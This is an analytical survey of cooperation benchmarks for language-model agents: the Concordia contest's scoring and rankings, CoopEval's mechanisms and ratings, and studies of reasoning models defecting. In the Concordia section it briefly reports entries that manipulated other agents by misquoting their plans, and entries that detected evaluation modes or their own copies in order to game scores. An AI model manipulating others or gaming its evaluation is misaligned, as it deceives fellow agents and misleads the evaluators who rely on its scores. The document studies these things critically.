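Concordia is an open-source platform on which language models act out a story. Each player describes in ordinary English what it tries to do. Another language model, the game master, decides what happens as a result and tells the players what they observe. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) base such environments on tabletop role-playing games. The uses they list for these environments include AI evaluation, social science and interactive fiction.

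Every agent in the contest ran on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The teams wrote only the harness, the code around the model, which could store memories, do arithmetic or ask the model a series of questions before the agent acted. A cap on model calls per step kept richer teams from gaining an advantage by paying for more calls. The contest therefore compared harnesses, whereas most benchmarks in earlier sections compare models.

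There were five kinds of scenario:

- **Reality Show:** Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Pub Coordination:** Friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling:** Merchants bargain over the price of fruit for several rounds.
- **Labor Collective Action:** Workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages.
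- **State Formation:** Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, and their elders also have to keep their own villagers on side.

The organisers tested each agent in Melting Pot's two modes. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent are in the majority, which tests whether their cooperation is stable and survives an uncooperative minority. In visitor mode, the focal agent is in the minority and has to recognise and adopt the customs of the background players. The organisers based these players on common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

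During the development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score. The final evaluation used 14 new scenarios, with different times, places, group sizes and background players. Each agent also played a character whose memories and social position its designers could not know in advance. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls. The five highest-rated agents then played in a final with a ready-made baseline called the rational agent.

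### The case for individual return

The argument starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. When other players are present, an agent must also achieve its goals with a wide range of them. If every scenario rewards the focal agent only for finding and securing gains that others share, its own return measures its skill at cooperating.

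An individual score has practical advantages over a group score. In principle, the focal agent gets no credit for generous neighbours who would have done well without it. An agent that lets others exploit it scores badly, as most people would want. An individual score also avoids weighing a better wage for one character against a cheaper apple for another, which any sum of payoffs does implicitly.

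The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The contest ranks entries by average returns, however, so social welfare affects the score only through the design of the scenarios.

### When free-riding pays

A small example with invented numbers shows when that design works. Suppose five workers choose whether to strike, and the boss gives in if at least three do. The pay rise is worth 4 to every worker, including those who did not strike, and anyone who works also earns a day's wage of 1. The background players always strike. As in the contest's labour scenario, a worker can defect to earn wages while others strike.

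| Mode | Focal choice | Own return | Share of workers striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident: four focal, one background | Strike | 4 | 100% |
| Resident: four focal, one background | Work | 1 | 20% |
| Visitor: one focal, four background | Strike | 4 | 100% |
| Visitor: one focal, four background | Work | 5 | 80% |

Scoring agents by their own return rewards strikers in resident mode, but in visitor mode it rewards the strike-breaker, because the strike succeeds without it. The premise holds for a visitor only if its choice affects the outcome. If the boss gave in only if all five workers went on strike, a visitor who worked would earn 1 instead of 4. The premise would also hold if the others abandoned the strike the next day, so that the visitor gained one day's extra wage but lost several days' pay rise. Conditional cooperators might abandon the strike, but naive altruists, one of the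 patterns the organisers had in mind, would not.

The same difficulty arises in other scenarios. In a prisoner's dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, defecting always earns more. In haggling, part of a merchant's return comes at the other side's expense. The organisers apply their negotiation label to scenarios in which an agent must get the best outcome for itself by communicating.

Smith and colleagues claim only that defecting "typically" lowered both social welfare and the agent's own performance. They included some background populations that offered no chance to cooperate, to see whether agents would adapt, and the test scenarios gave agents chances to exploit irrational players. A high return in such a scenario may reflect good self-defence or successful exploitation, but not mutual gain. Running an agent that always defects through all 14 scenarios would directly test whether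 defecting lowers an agent's own return. In any scenario where it scored well, own return would not measure cooperation.

### Two descriptions of the score

The formal part of the paper describes a different score, the proportion of all players in a scenario who play cooperative strategies. The last column of the table gives this score for the strike. It ranks the visitor's two choices in the opposite order from the visitor's own return, so the two definitions can produce different winners. The score also varies little in visitor mode, because the four loyal strikers keep it at 80% or above whatever the focal agent does.

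According to the appendix, the organisers based cooperation scores on individual returns. In every scenario, a language model turned the outcome of the story into a number for each agent. The analysis also suggests that the scores were returns, because the researchers rescaled them using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum. Proportions would not need this, since they already run from 0 to 1. The researchers also had to replace some scores of minus infinity, which no proportion can produce. The call for entries announced average returns as well. The formal definition probably describes the organisers' ideal, while the contest most likely ranked agents by their individual returns. The contest's code is public as version 1.8.9 of Concordia, so anyone reusing the results can check how each scenario computed its score.

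### Copies, colluders and manipulation

Some teams designed their agents for the scoring system as much as for the scenarios. One entry, Secret AIgent, tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Another, Sherlock, tried to tell whether it was in resident or visitor mode and chose its strategy to match. In the invented strike, an agent that did this perfectly would strike among its copies, for a return of 4, and work among strangers, for a return of 5. It would beat an agent that always strikes, even though it never cooperates with a stranger who is not essential to it.

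Secret AIgent came 20th of 26 by the contest's main rating and Sherlock 23rd, so mode detection was not enough to do well. Their low rankings may reflect the limits of Gemma 2 9B more than those of the idea. Participants found that the model's words often did not match its later actions, and a plan that depends on recognising other players needs a model that can carry it out consistently.

An entry called peace_agent went further and tried to manipulate the other players' reasoning. It selectively repeated what they had said they would do, with changes, to exploit language models' tendency to pick up patterns from their prompts. Its developers described the contest as competitive and zero-sum, which is almost the opposite of what the organisers intended. The ranking was zero-sum because one entry could move up only if another moved down, but the scenarios themselves were not.

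The winner, taehun_cgcal, came closer to the organisers' idea. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, designed it to look for common ground among the other players while considering its own expected profit. The third-placed agent gave every possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. This rule was a way to avoid harm to itself, and it led to cooperation only where the scenario penalised refusing to cooperate.

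Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest, and some participants complained that measures such as the Elo rating did not always match intuitive notions of cooperation. The complaint has some basis, because Elo records only which of two agents scored higher. If two agents both reach a fair deal in the same haggling scenario and one gets a slightly better price, that agent receives full credit for a win.

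Smith and colleagues offer some evidence that returns and cooperation were linked. They had a language model read the transcripts and rate each agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, and these ratings correlated with returns. But the judging model's standards look lenient in the sample transcripts. Maeve, a fruit seller, says she paid two coins each for some bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half, and later for one and a quarter. If she really paid two, she would lose money on every apple. The model's summary describes her as adaptable, patient and cooperative in intent. It also describes Ivy, a buyer who fails to reach a deal, as cooperative in intent. These descriptions seem to reflect the tone of a conversation more than its result.

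### From scores to an Elo rating

An agent's raw scores are not comparable between scenarios. A merchant might earn between 0 and 20 coins, and a striker between 0 and 5 points. Min–max normalisation puts them on a common scale:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

A merchant who earns 5 of a possible 20 coins has a normalised score of 0.25. The organisers used normalised scores to analyse performance, but they ranked agents by Elo, a rating system from chess, because randomised settings in the scenarios also affected how much an agent could earn.

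Elo predicts the result of each match from the two ratings and then corrects them. If agents A and B have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, A's expected score on the standard scale is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}},$$

and after the match its new rating is

$$r_A' = r_A + K\,(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the correction. An agent gains many points by beating a stronger opponent and few by beating a weaker one.

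The method has known weaknesses. According to the documentation for Scorio, a software package for ranking models, the ratings change after every match, so the final figures depend on the order of the matches. Ratings can also shift when many similar agents enter, a problem that Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to remove in *Deviation Ratings*. Small gaps between ratings also mean little. The contest's fifth and sixth agents had ratings of 1562 and 1558, which predicts that the fifth would win 50.6% of matches between them. Of the two, only the fifth went into the final, and it eventually took third place.

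### Ranking by votes

Smith and colleagues therefore recomputed the rankings with voting methods, which treat each scenario as a ballot that ranks the agents by score. One agent beats another if it ranks higher on a majority of ballots.

**Copeland's method** counts how many other agents each agent beats, with half a point for a tie.

**Ranked pairs** accepts majorities one by one, from largest to smallest. It skips any majority that would create a cycle with those already accepted, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

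**Maximal lotteries** give each agent a probability of being chosen as the winner. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s probability, and $m_{ij}$ is the number of ballots that put $i$ above $j$ minus the number that put $j$ above $i$, the probabilities must satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i\, m_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } j,$$

so that no agent beats the random choice on average. To get a full ranking, the iterative version puts the agents with a positive probability in the top tier, removes them and repeats the procedure for the rest.

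**Evaluation without aggregation** is an experimental method that treats each repeated run of a scenario as a separate election, rather than averaging the runs first.

Two small examples with ten ballots each show how the rules can disagree:

| | Ballots | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example 1** | 6 × (A, B, C), 4 × (B, C, A) | 6–4 | 10–0 | 6–4 |
| **Example 2** | 4 × (A, B, C), 3 × (B, C, A), 3 × (C, A, B) | 7–3 | 7–3 | 4–6 |

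In the first example, A beats both B and C, so Copeland's method and ranked pairs put it first, and a maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. But B wins 14 of its 20 comparisons and A only 12, because B never loses to C. Elo follows the overall record when all agents play equally often, so it puts B first, apart from the effects of match order.

The second example is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each agent beats one other, so Copeland's method declares a three-way tie. Ranked pairs accepts the two 7–3 majorities, skips the 6–4 majority for C over A, and ranks the agents A, B, C. The maximal lottery gives A and C 40% each and B 20%.

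### How the rankings changed

The table shows how the six finalists ranked among all 26 agents in the evaluation phase and how they finished in the final. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Without aggregation | Final, Elo | Final, voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
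| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

Since only the top five agents advanced to the final, the choice of ranking rule also determined which agents could win. The eventual winner would have missed the final under ranked pairs or evaluation without aggregation. Maximal lotteries would have excluded the agent that came third. Copeland's method would have kept all three prize-winners but replaced SSCT_super_agent with an agent that Elo ranked seventh.

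The column for ranked pairs may be mislabelled. Its published scores add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents. Copeland scores always add up to this number because each comparison is worth exactly one point, but ranked-pairs scores need not. A correct ranked-pairs count also could not produce the tie for first place, because in2ai_megamind beat all 25 other agents by Copeland's method, and ranked pairs always puts such an agent alone at the top. The column therefore looks like a second Copeland count based on different comparisons, perhaps of single runs. The winner's eighth place still shows that rank depends on the scoring method, though the method behind that result is probably not ranked pairs.

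The paper's text contradicts its tables in several places:

- It states that the winner was never among the top five during the evaluation, but the winner was fourth by Elo, fourth by maximal lotteries and joint second by Copeland's method.
- It describes the top three agents as consistent across all methods. The top three by Elo did stay in the top six everywhere, but fluffyagent_v16 dropped to fifth by maximal lotteries and SSCT_super_agent to sixth by Copeland's method.
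- It calls fluffyagent_v16 the sole winner without aggregation. The scores instead fit a top tier of five agents, in which fluffyagent_v16 has a third of the probability.
- It refers to the finalists as the top six agents, although the sixth was the baseline, which Elo had ranked 16th.

In the final, all three voting rules gave the same order. Each finalist had beaten all those below it in a majority of comparisons, so any rule based on majorities would have returned that order. Smith and colleagues present the agreement as a sign of robustness, but it is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, and it leaves open whether a new set of matches would produce the same order.

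The Elo ranking had the same first three places but differed on the rest. in2ai_megamind came last, 26 points below the baseline, although it beat the baseline in a majority of comparisons. As in the first example above, an agent can win narrowly against weak opponents and lose heavily to strong ones, which lowers its rating without changing which opponents it beats in a majority of comparisons. At a gap of 26 points, the baseline would be expected to win about 54% of matches against in2ai_megamind, so the Elo ranking alone does not reliably show that in2ai_megamind was the worst agent.

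The larger change is harder to dismiss, because in2ai_megamind had beaten every other agent in the evaluation phase and then lost to three of them in the final. The agents mostly faced players written by the organisers in the evaluation, but they faced one another in the final. The team built in2ai_megamind to choose, from a set of "expert" personalities, the one best suited to counter its opponents. It may have done worse in the final because its choices worked better against the organisers' simple players than against agents that were also reasoning about their opponents. Always-defect loses first place for a similar reason when always-cooperate leaves the tournament. Luck may also have contributed, since the agents' ratings were close together in the evaluation.

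### Low scores and difficult skills

The average agent had a normalised score of 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Results were well below half of the theoretical maximum in most scenarios, but almost 90% of it in one.

A score of 0.426 does not mean that agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation. If the theoretical maximum is the most that the focal agent could earn, it may be a payoff from exploiting someone. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, exploiting a cooperator scores 1, mutual cooperation 0.67 and mutual defection 0.33, so a group that cooperated perfectly would score a third below the maximum.

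Comparing agents with the baseline avoids this problem. In *Concordia Contest*, the organisers' announcement of the results, the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 of the 25 entries did better than the strongest baseline. But when Smith and colleagues modelled the scores and allowed for differences between scenarios, only five did significantly better than the rational-agent baseline, and most were about as good or significantly worse. At least ten of the 15 could therefore have beaten the baseline by chance.

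The organisers had also labelled each scenario in advance with the skills they expected it to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios labelled with persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tests the skills it was meant to.

With eight labels for only five kinds of scenario, the labels overlap too much to support firm conclusions about single skills. Persuasion applies to everything except Haggling, so any apparent effect of persuasion could instead arise because haggling is easier or has a more generous scale. Coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to Pub Coordination, so if agents did badly there, we couldn't tell from the scores which of the three was responsible.

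A further analysis estimated a profile of abilities for each agent. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The profiles predicted new scores better than an agent's average did, though not for every agent. The researchers had kept only the labels associated with lower scores, which partly explains the finding that the remaining labels mark difficult scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws up similar profiles of prosocial abilities for the contest based on Melting Pot.

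Some differences between entries may have had little to do with social skill. In the survey, teams that rated themselves highly at programming finished higher (a correlation of −0.81 with rank, where 1 is best). Self-rated knowledge of game theory had little relation to rank, and teams with more experience of language models tended to finish lower (+0.48). These figures are rough because they cover at most 20 teams, but they suggest that reliable code mattered more than a theory of cooperation. Fourteen teams also reported that a shortage of computing power had held them back, and a change of evaluation model during the contest disrupted earlier comparisons.

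Several participants reported that their agents did much better in the development phase than in the final evaluation. The participants may have tuned their agents to the public scenarios, in which case the held-out scenarios revealed this overfitting, as intended. Smith and colleagues caution that the low scores may therefore not show the limits of what language models can do. Gemma 2 9B, the only model the contest tested, sometimes failed to produce relevant text.

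### Majorities and minorities with newer models

No evaluation of newer models on the contest's scenarios seems to have appeared since, so its scores describe a small model from 2024. A recent experiment does vary the same feature as the resident and visitor modes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) puts two models together in groups of six and changes how many seats each one holds. They play a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which the players pay into a common fund and may all lose what they have kept if the fund misses its target. The results for groups with Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently the percentage that reached the target, were:

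| Other model in the group | Haiku in 1 seat | Haiku in 3 seats | Haiku in 5 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53 | 73 | 97 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23 | 77 | 100 |

When Haiku was the resident, holding five of the six seats, it succeeded almost every time, whichever model held the sixth. When it was the visitor, holding one seat, its success rate ranged from 23% to 100% depending on the other five players. A visitor's result therefore depends largely on its hosts, and two visitors are comparable only if they visit the same group.

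Even then, a contest's ranking of visitors can depend on which model hosts them. Groups of five Qwen3-235B copies and one visitor reached the target in 23% of games when the visitor was Haiku and in none when it was Gemini. When the hosts were five copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, groups succeeded in 53% of games with Haiku and 90% with Gemini. Groups made up only of Luna appear to have succeeded in 75% to 80% of games, so adding Haiku made them less successful, even though groups made up only of Haiku never failed.

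## CoopEval: three ratings of the same play

A visitor's score in the Concordia contest depended heavily on its hosts. In CoopEval, every model plays every other model and copies of itself. Tewolde and colleagues rate the same results in three ways, each with a different assumption about which opponents matter. They also vary the rules to find out which ones let selfish agents cooperate.

### Four dilemmas and six models

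CoopEval includes the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 used earlier, and three other social dilemmas:

- **Public goods game:** Three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution. Each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by one always pays, so two players who reason this through end up at 2, when both could have had 5.
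- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the investor invests and the other shares. If the second player keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor nothing. An investor who foresees this holds back, and both earn 4.

The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which takes part twice, with reasoning and without. The prompt gives each model the objective of maximising its total points and labels the moves A0, A1 and so on. A model answers with a percentage for each move, and the program draws a move at random using those percentages. Every model except the non-reasoning Gemini must think step by step before answering. Each combination of models runs three times.

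### Four ways to support cooperation

The models play each game once without support, and then under four "cooperation mechanisms":

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and see their last three rounds. The prompt gives an 80% chance of another round. The program always plays 15 rounds, but gives later rounds less weight, to match the chance of reaching them.
- **Reputation:** Players meet new partners every round and see the partners' records. One version shows only a partner's own recent games, and the other also traces the records of the players it met in them.
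- **Mediator:** Each player proposes a rule for a mediator, which moves on behalf of everyone who delegates to it and chooses the move by how many have delegated. The players vote on the proposals, and then each decides whether to delegate or to move for itself.
- **Contract:** Each player proposes payments tied to moves, such as a fine that defectors pay to the others. The players vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if all of them sign it.

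Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain cooperation among purely self-interested players. If some outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does, then the game with the mechanism added has an equilibrium in which the players reach that outcome. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. For most mechanisms, the equilibrium is "subgame perfect", which means that players would still want to carry out their threats if someone broke the agreement. If players see only their partner's own record, or if the records go back only a few rounds, as in the experiments, the proof guarantees only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on empty threats.

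In the proof, everyone cooperates until somebody deviates, and then everyone returns to the bad equilibrium. This threat, like tit-for-tat, deters defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The temptation is greatest in the trust game, where the second player gains 10 by keeping the returns but then loses 6 in each later round. Deterring this requires at least a 62.5% chance of another round. At the 80% chance used in the experiments, the expected loss is 24.

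A suitable mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. A suitable contract transfers 2 points from a defector to the other player. Defecting then earns 1 point and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does, so cooperation becomes the dominant move.

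The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee that players will cooperate, because everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Where there is a contract, everyone also refuses to sign it in that equilibrium.

### Mean payoff and fitness

The first rating is a model's mean payoff across all match-ups, which treats every model as an equally common opponent. The second, fitness, asks how well a model does after users have moved to the more successful models. It uses replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory by which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If $x_i$ is the population share of model $i$ and $u(i,j)$ its payoff against model $j$, then each step computes

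$$f_i = \sum_j x_j\, u(i,j), \qquad x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}} .$$

The shares start out equal. After 1,000 steps, the fitness rating of model $i$ is $f_i$, its payoff against the population that remains.

The three strategies from the ten-round example show how much this can change. Each cell gives a strategy's share of the population, followed by its payoff against that population:

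| Step | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 13.3 | 33.3%, 17.3 | 33.3%, 16.3 |
| 2 | 19.7%, 11.5 | 42.5%, 14.7 | 37.8%, 15.3 |
| 4 | 11.1%, 11.5 | 42.6%, 13.2 | 46.3%, 15.3 |
| 10 | 4.6%, 18.7 | 6.7%, 12.7 | 88.7%, 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4%, 20.0 | 0.0%, 12.8 | 95.6%, 20.0 |

Always-defect leads at first and spreads mainly by displacing always-cooperate, the strategy it earns the most points against. After two steps tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect, and after four it is also more common. Defectors peak at 44% of the population, fall below 1% by step 13 and then die out.

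Always-defect had the highest mean payoff and always-cooperate the lowest. Always-defect now has the lowest fitness, and always-cooperate ties with tit-for-tat for the highest, although few always-cooperators are left. Always-cooperate is still as easy to exploit, but its fitness is high because tit-for-tat has driven out the strategy that exploited it.

### Deviation ratings

The third rating comes from Marris and colleagues. Imagine an adviser who picks a pair of strategies at random, one for each player, from a known distribution $\sigma$. A player can follow the advice or commit in advance to a fixed strategy $x$. If nobody gains by committing, $\sigma$ is a "coarse correlated equilibrium". For two players in symmetric positions, the deviation rating of $x$ is the average gain from committing to it,

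$$r(x) = \sum_{a,b} \sigma^*(a,b)\,\bigl[u(x,b) - u(a,b)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma^*$ is the strictest such equilibrium, the one that players would lose most by leaving. To find it, the method makes the largest gain from any commitment as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit, and repeats the procedure for the rest. No rating is above zero, and ratings closer to zero are better.

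In the three-strategy example, the strictest equilibrium recommends always-defect to both players eight times in nine and tit-for-tat to both once in nine. Following the advice earns 11.1 points on average. Committing to always-defect or to tit-for-tat earns 10.2, and committing to always-cooperate earns 2.2. The three ratings therefore produce three different orders:

| Strategy | Mean payoff | Fitness | Deviation rating |
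|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 13.3 | 20.0 | −8.9 |
| Always-defect | 17.3 | 12.8 | −0.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 16.3 | 20.0 | −0.9 |

Always-defect ties for first place in the deviation rating, so a good rating is not evidence of cooperation. Marris and colleagues note that strict equilibria tend to have high payoffs, but in this one players defect in most matches.

The main advantage of deviation ratings is that adding copies of a strategy doesn't change them, whereas it can change mean payoffs. If a second always-cooperate player joins the example, always-defect's lead over tit-for-tat grows from 1 point to 3.25. If a second tit-for-tat player joins instead, tit-for-tat takes first place, by 17.25 to 16. This matters in CoopEval because the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash may play very similarly.

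Deviation ratings also produce many ties. Marris and colleagues applied them to LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks for language models, on which Elo and plain averages gave nearly identical results. The deviation ratings tied four models for first place because each was strong at something different. CoopEval reports only each model's rank by deviation rating, averaged over games and runs. With six models, the average rank is 3.5.

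### How the models' ranks change

Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is what a player earns when everyone defects and 1 is what it earns when everyone cooperates. Without support, GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, is the only one that often cooperates. It plays the cooperative move about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. It would rank first by cooperation rate, but it ranks last on all three ratings, including mean payoff. Its mean payoff is negative, at −0.132, because defectors exploit it.

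The other models' positive scores come largely from playing GPT-4o. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always defects earns 1 point against each of the five defectors, including its own copy, and would average 2 points against GPT-4o if GPT-4o cooperated half the time. The mean would be 7/6, or 1.167, exactly what GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning scored. GPT-4o may not be cooperating out of generosity. In some cases it worked out that one move was dominant and still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

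Contracts change the ranks more:

| Model (with contracts) | Mean payoff | Fitness | Average deviation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.138 | 0.999 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.055 | 0.979 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.778 | 0.714 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.372 | 4.8 |

A player scores 1 when everyone cooperates, but individual scores can be higher. A player who defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma scores 2, and contract payments can also lift a player above 1. The average over all players cannot exceed 1, because in these four games no outcome gives the group more than full cooperation does, and payments only move points between players. So when one player scores above 1, at least one other must score below 1.

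Claude is fifth by mean payoff, fourth by fitness and joint third by deviation rank. Its mean is low because of the public goods game, where it averaged 0.846 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. In the other three games alone, it would have ranked third. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, and find that this usually stops hurting it once selection has reduced the shares of GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defect. Claude's public goods average varied widely between runs, with a margin of 0.624 points, so its fifth place is uncertain.

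Qwen moves the other way. In one example of the public goods game with contracts, it starts with the second-highest payoff of the six models and ends with the second-lowest, as the models it did well against disappear. That drop is unusually large. Averaged over the three runs, Qwen ranks first in that game by mean payoff (1.776 points) and third by fitness (1.472).

The Gemini models do well on all three ratings with repetition, mediators and contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues rank them best overall. With reputation, however, the two Gemini models have the lowest mean payoffs in both versions, and Qwen has the highest. Reputation has no fitness or deviation ratings, because partners change every round and the results do not form a table of pairings.

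### What the group earns

CoopEval also measures how well the whole population does under each mechanism. The columns for single games apply the same scale to the average payoffs, and the last column weights each model by its share of the population after selection:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
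| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts do best on average, but mostly because of their results in the public goods game. In the trust game, plain repetition does better. Contracts need only one good proposal to work, and in the public goods game, 94% of the contracts models proposed made cooperation at least weakly dominant, meaning it never earned less than defecting. Mediators do worse at first because GPT-4o and Qwen often fail to delegate.

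Repetition falls short in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defect in the first round. Selection removes this weakness almost completely and raises the score from 0.587 to 0.992. Without support, selection eliminates GPT-4o, and the score falls from 0.072 to 0.021.

The scores after selection describe the surviving models, which may be few. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, the final population earned the maximum of 5 points. Gemini with reasoning also earned 5 against that population, and no other model averaged more than 4.3. The near-perfect result may therefore describe Gemini playing mostly against itself. Selection also started from only six models. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how the mechanisms would perform with purpose-built agents, such as the exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy.

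The theorem does not predict which mechanisms work best in practice. Its guarantee is stronger for reputation with the longer record, but the models cooperated more with the shorter one, which shows only the partner's own record. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Players have more reason to cooperate when the game is likely to last longer, but in the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%.

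Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily a model can see what they change. A contract states the new incentives explicitly, whereas a reputation system requires the model to interpret a history. Tewolde adds that the benchmark tests one or two versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed standard of good behaviour might do better.

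### Does reasoning make models defect?

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperate less than other models. CoopEval found that recent models defect in one-shot games whether they reason or not.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without, in 100 trials of each game. In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pool that doubles and is shared equally. The cooperation rates were:

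| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

In a further test, GPT-4o had to reason in a set number of steps before choosing. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% with no added reasoning to 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again lowered the rate by 58%.

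Li and Shirado then mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Within mixed groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less, so o1 would rank higher on an individual score and GPT-4o on a group score. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These figures are consistent with the net gain from contributions, which is 100 points per contribution and at most 4,000 per group. If that is what they measure, they correspond to cooperation rates of 98% and 18.5%, and the group score contains the same information as the cooperation rate.

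In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Contributions grow by 60%, and the group's members share them equally. In one group, members can also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent adds 1 to another member's payoff or subtracts 3 from it. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes. Free riders are agents that contribute 5 tokens or fewer.

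| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

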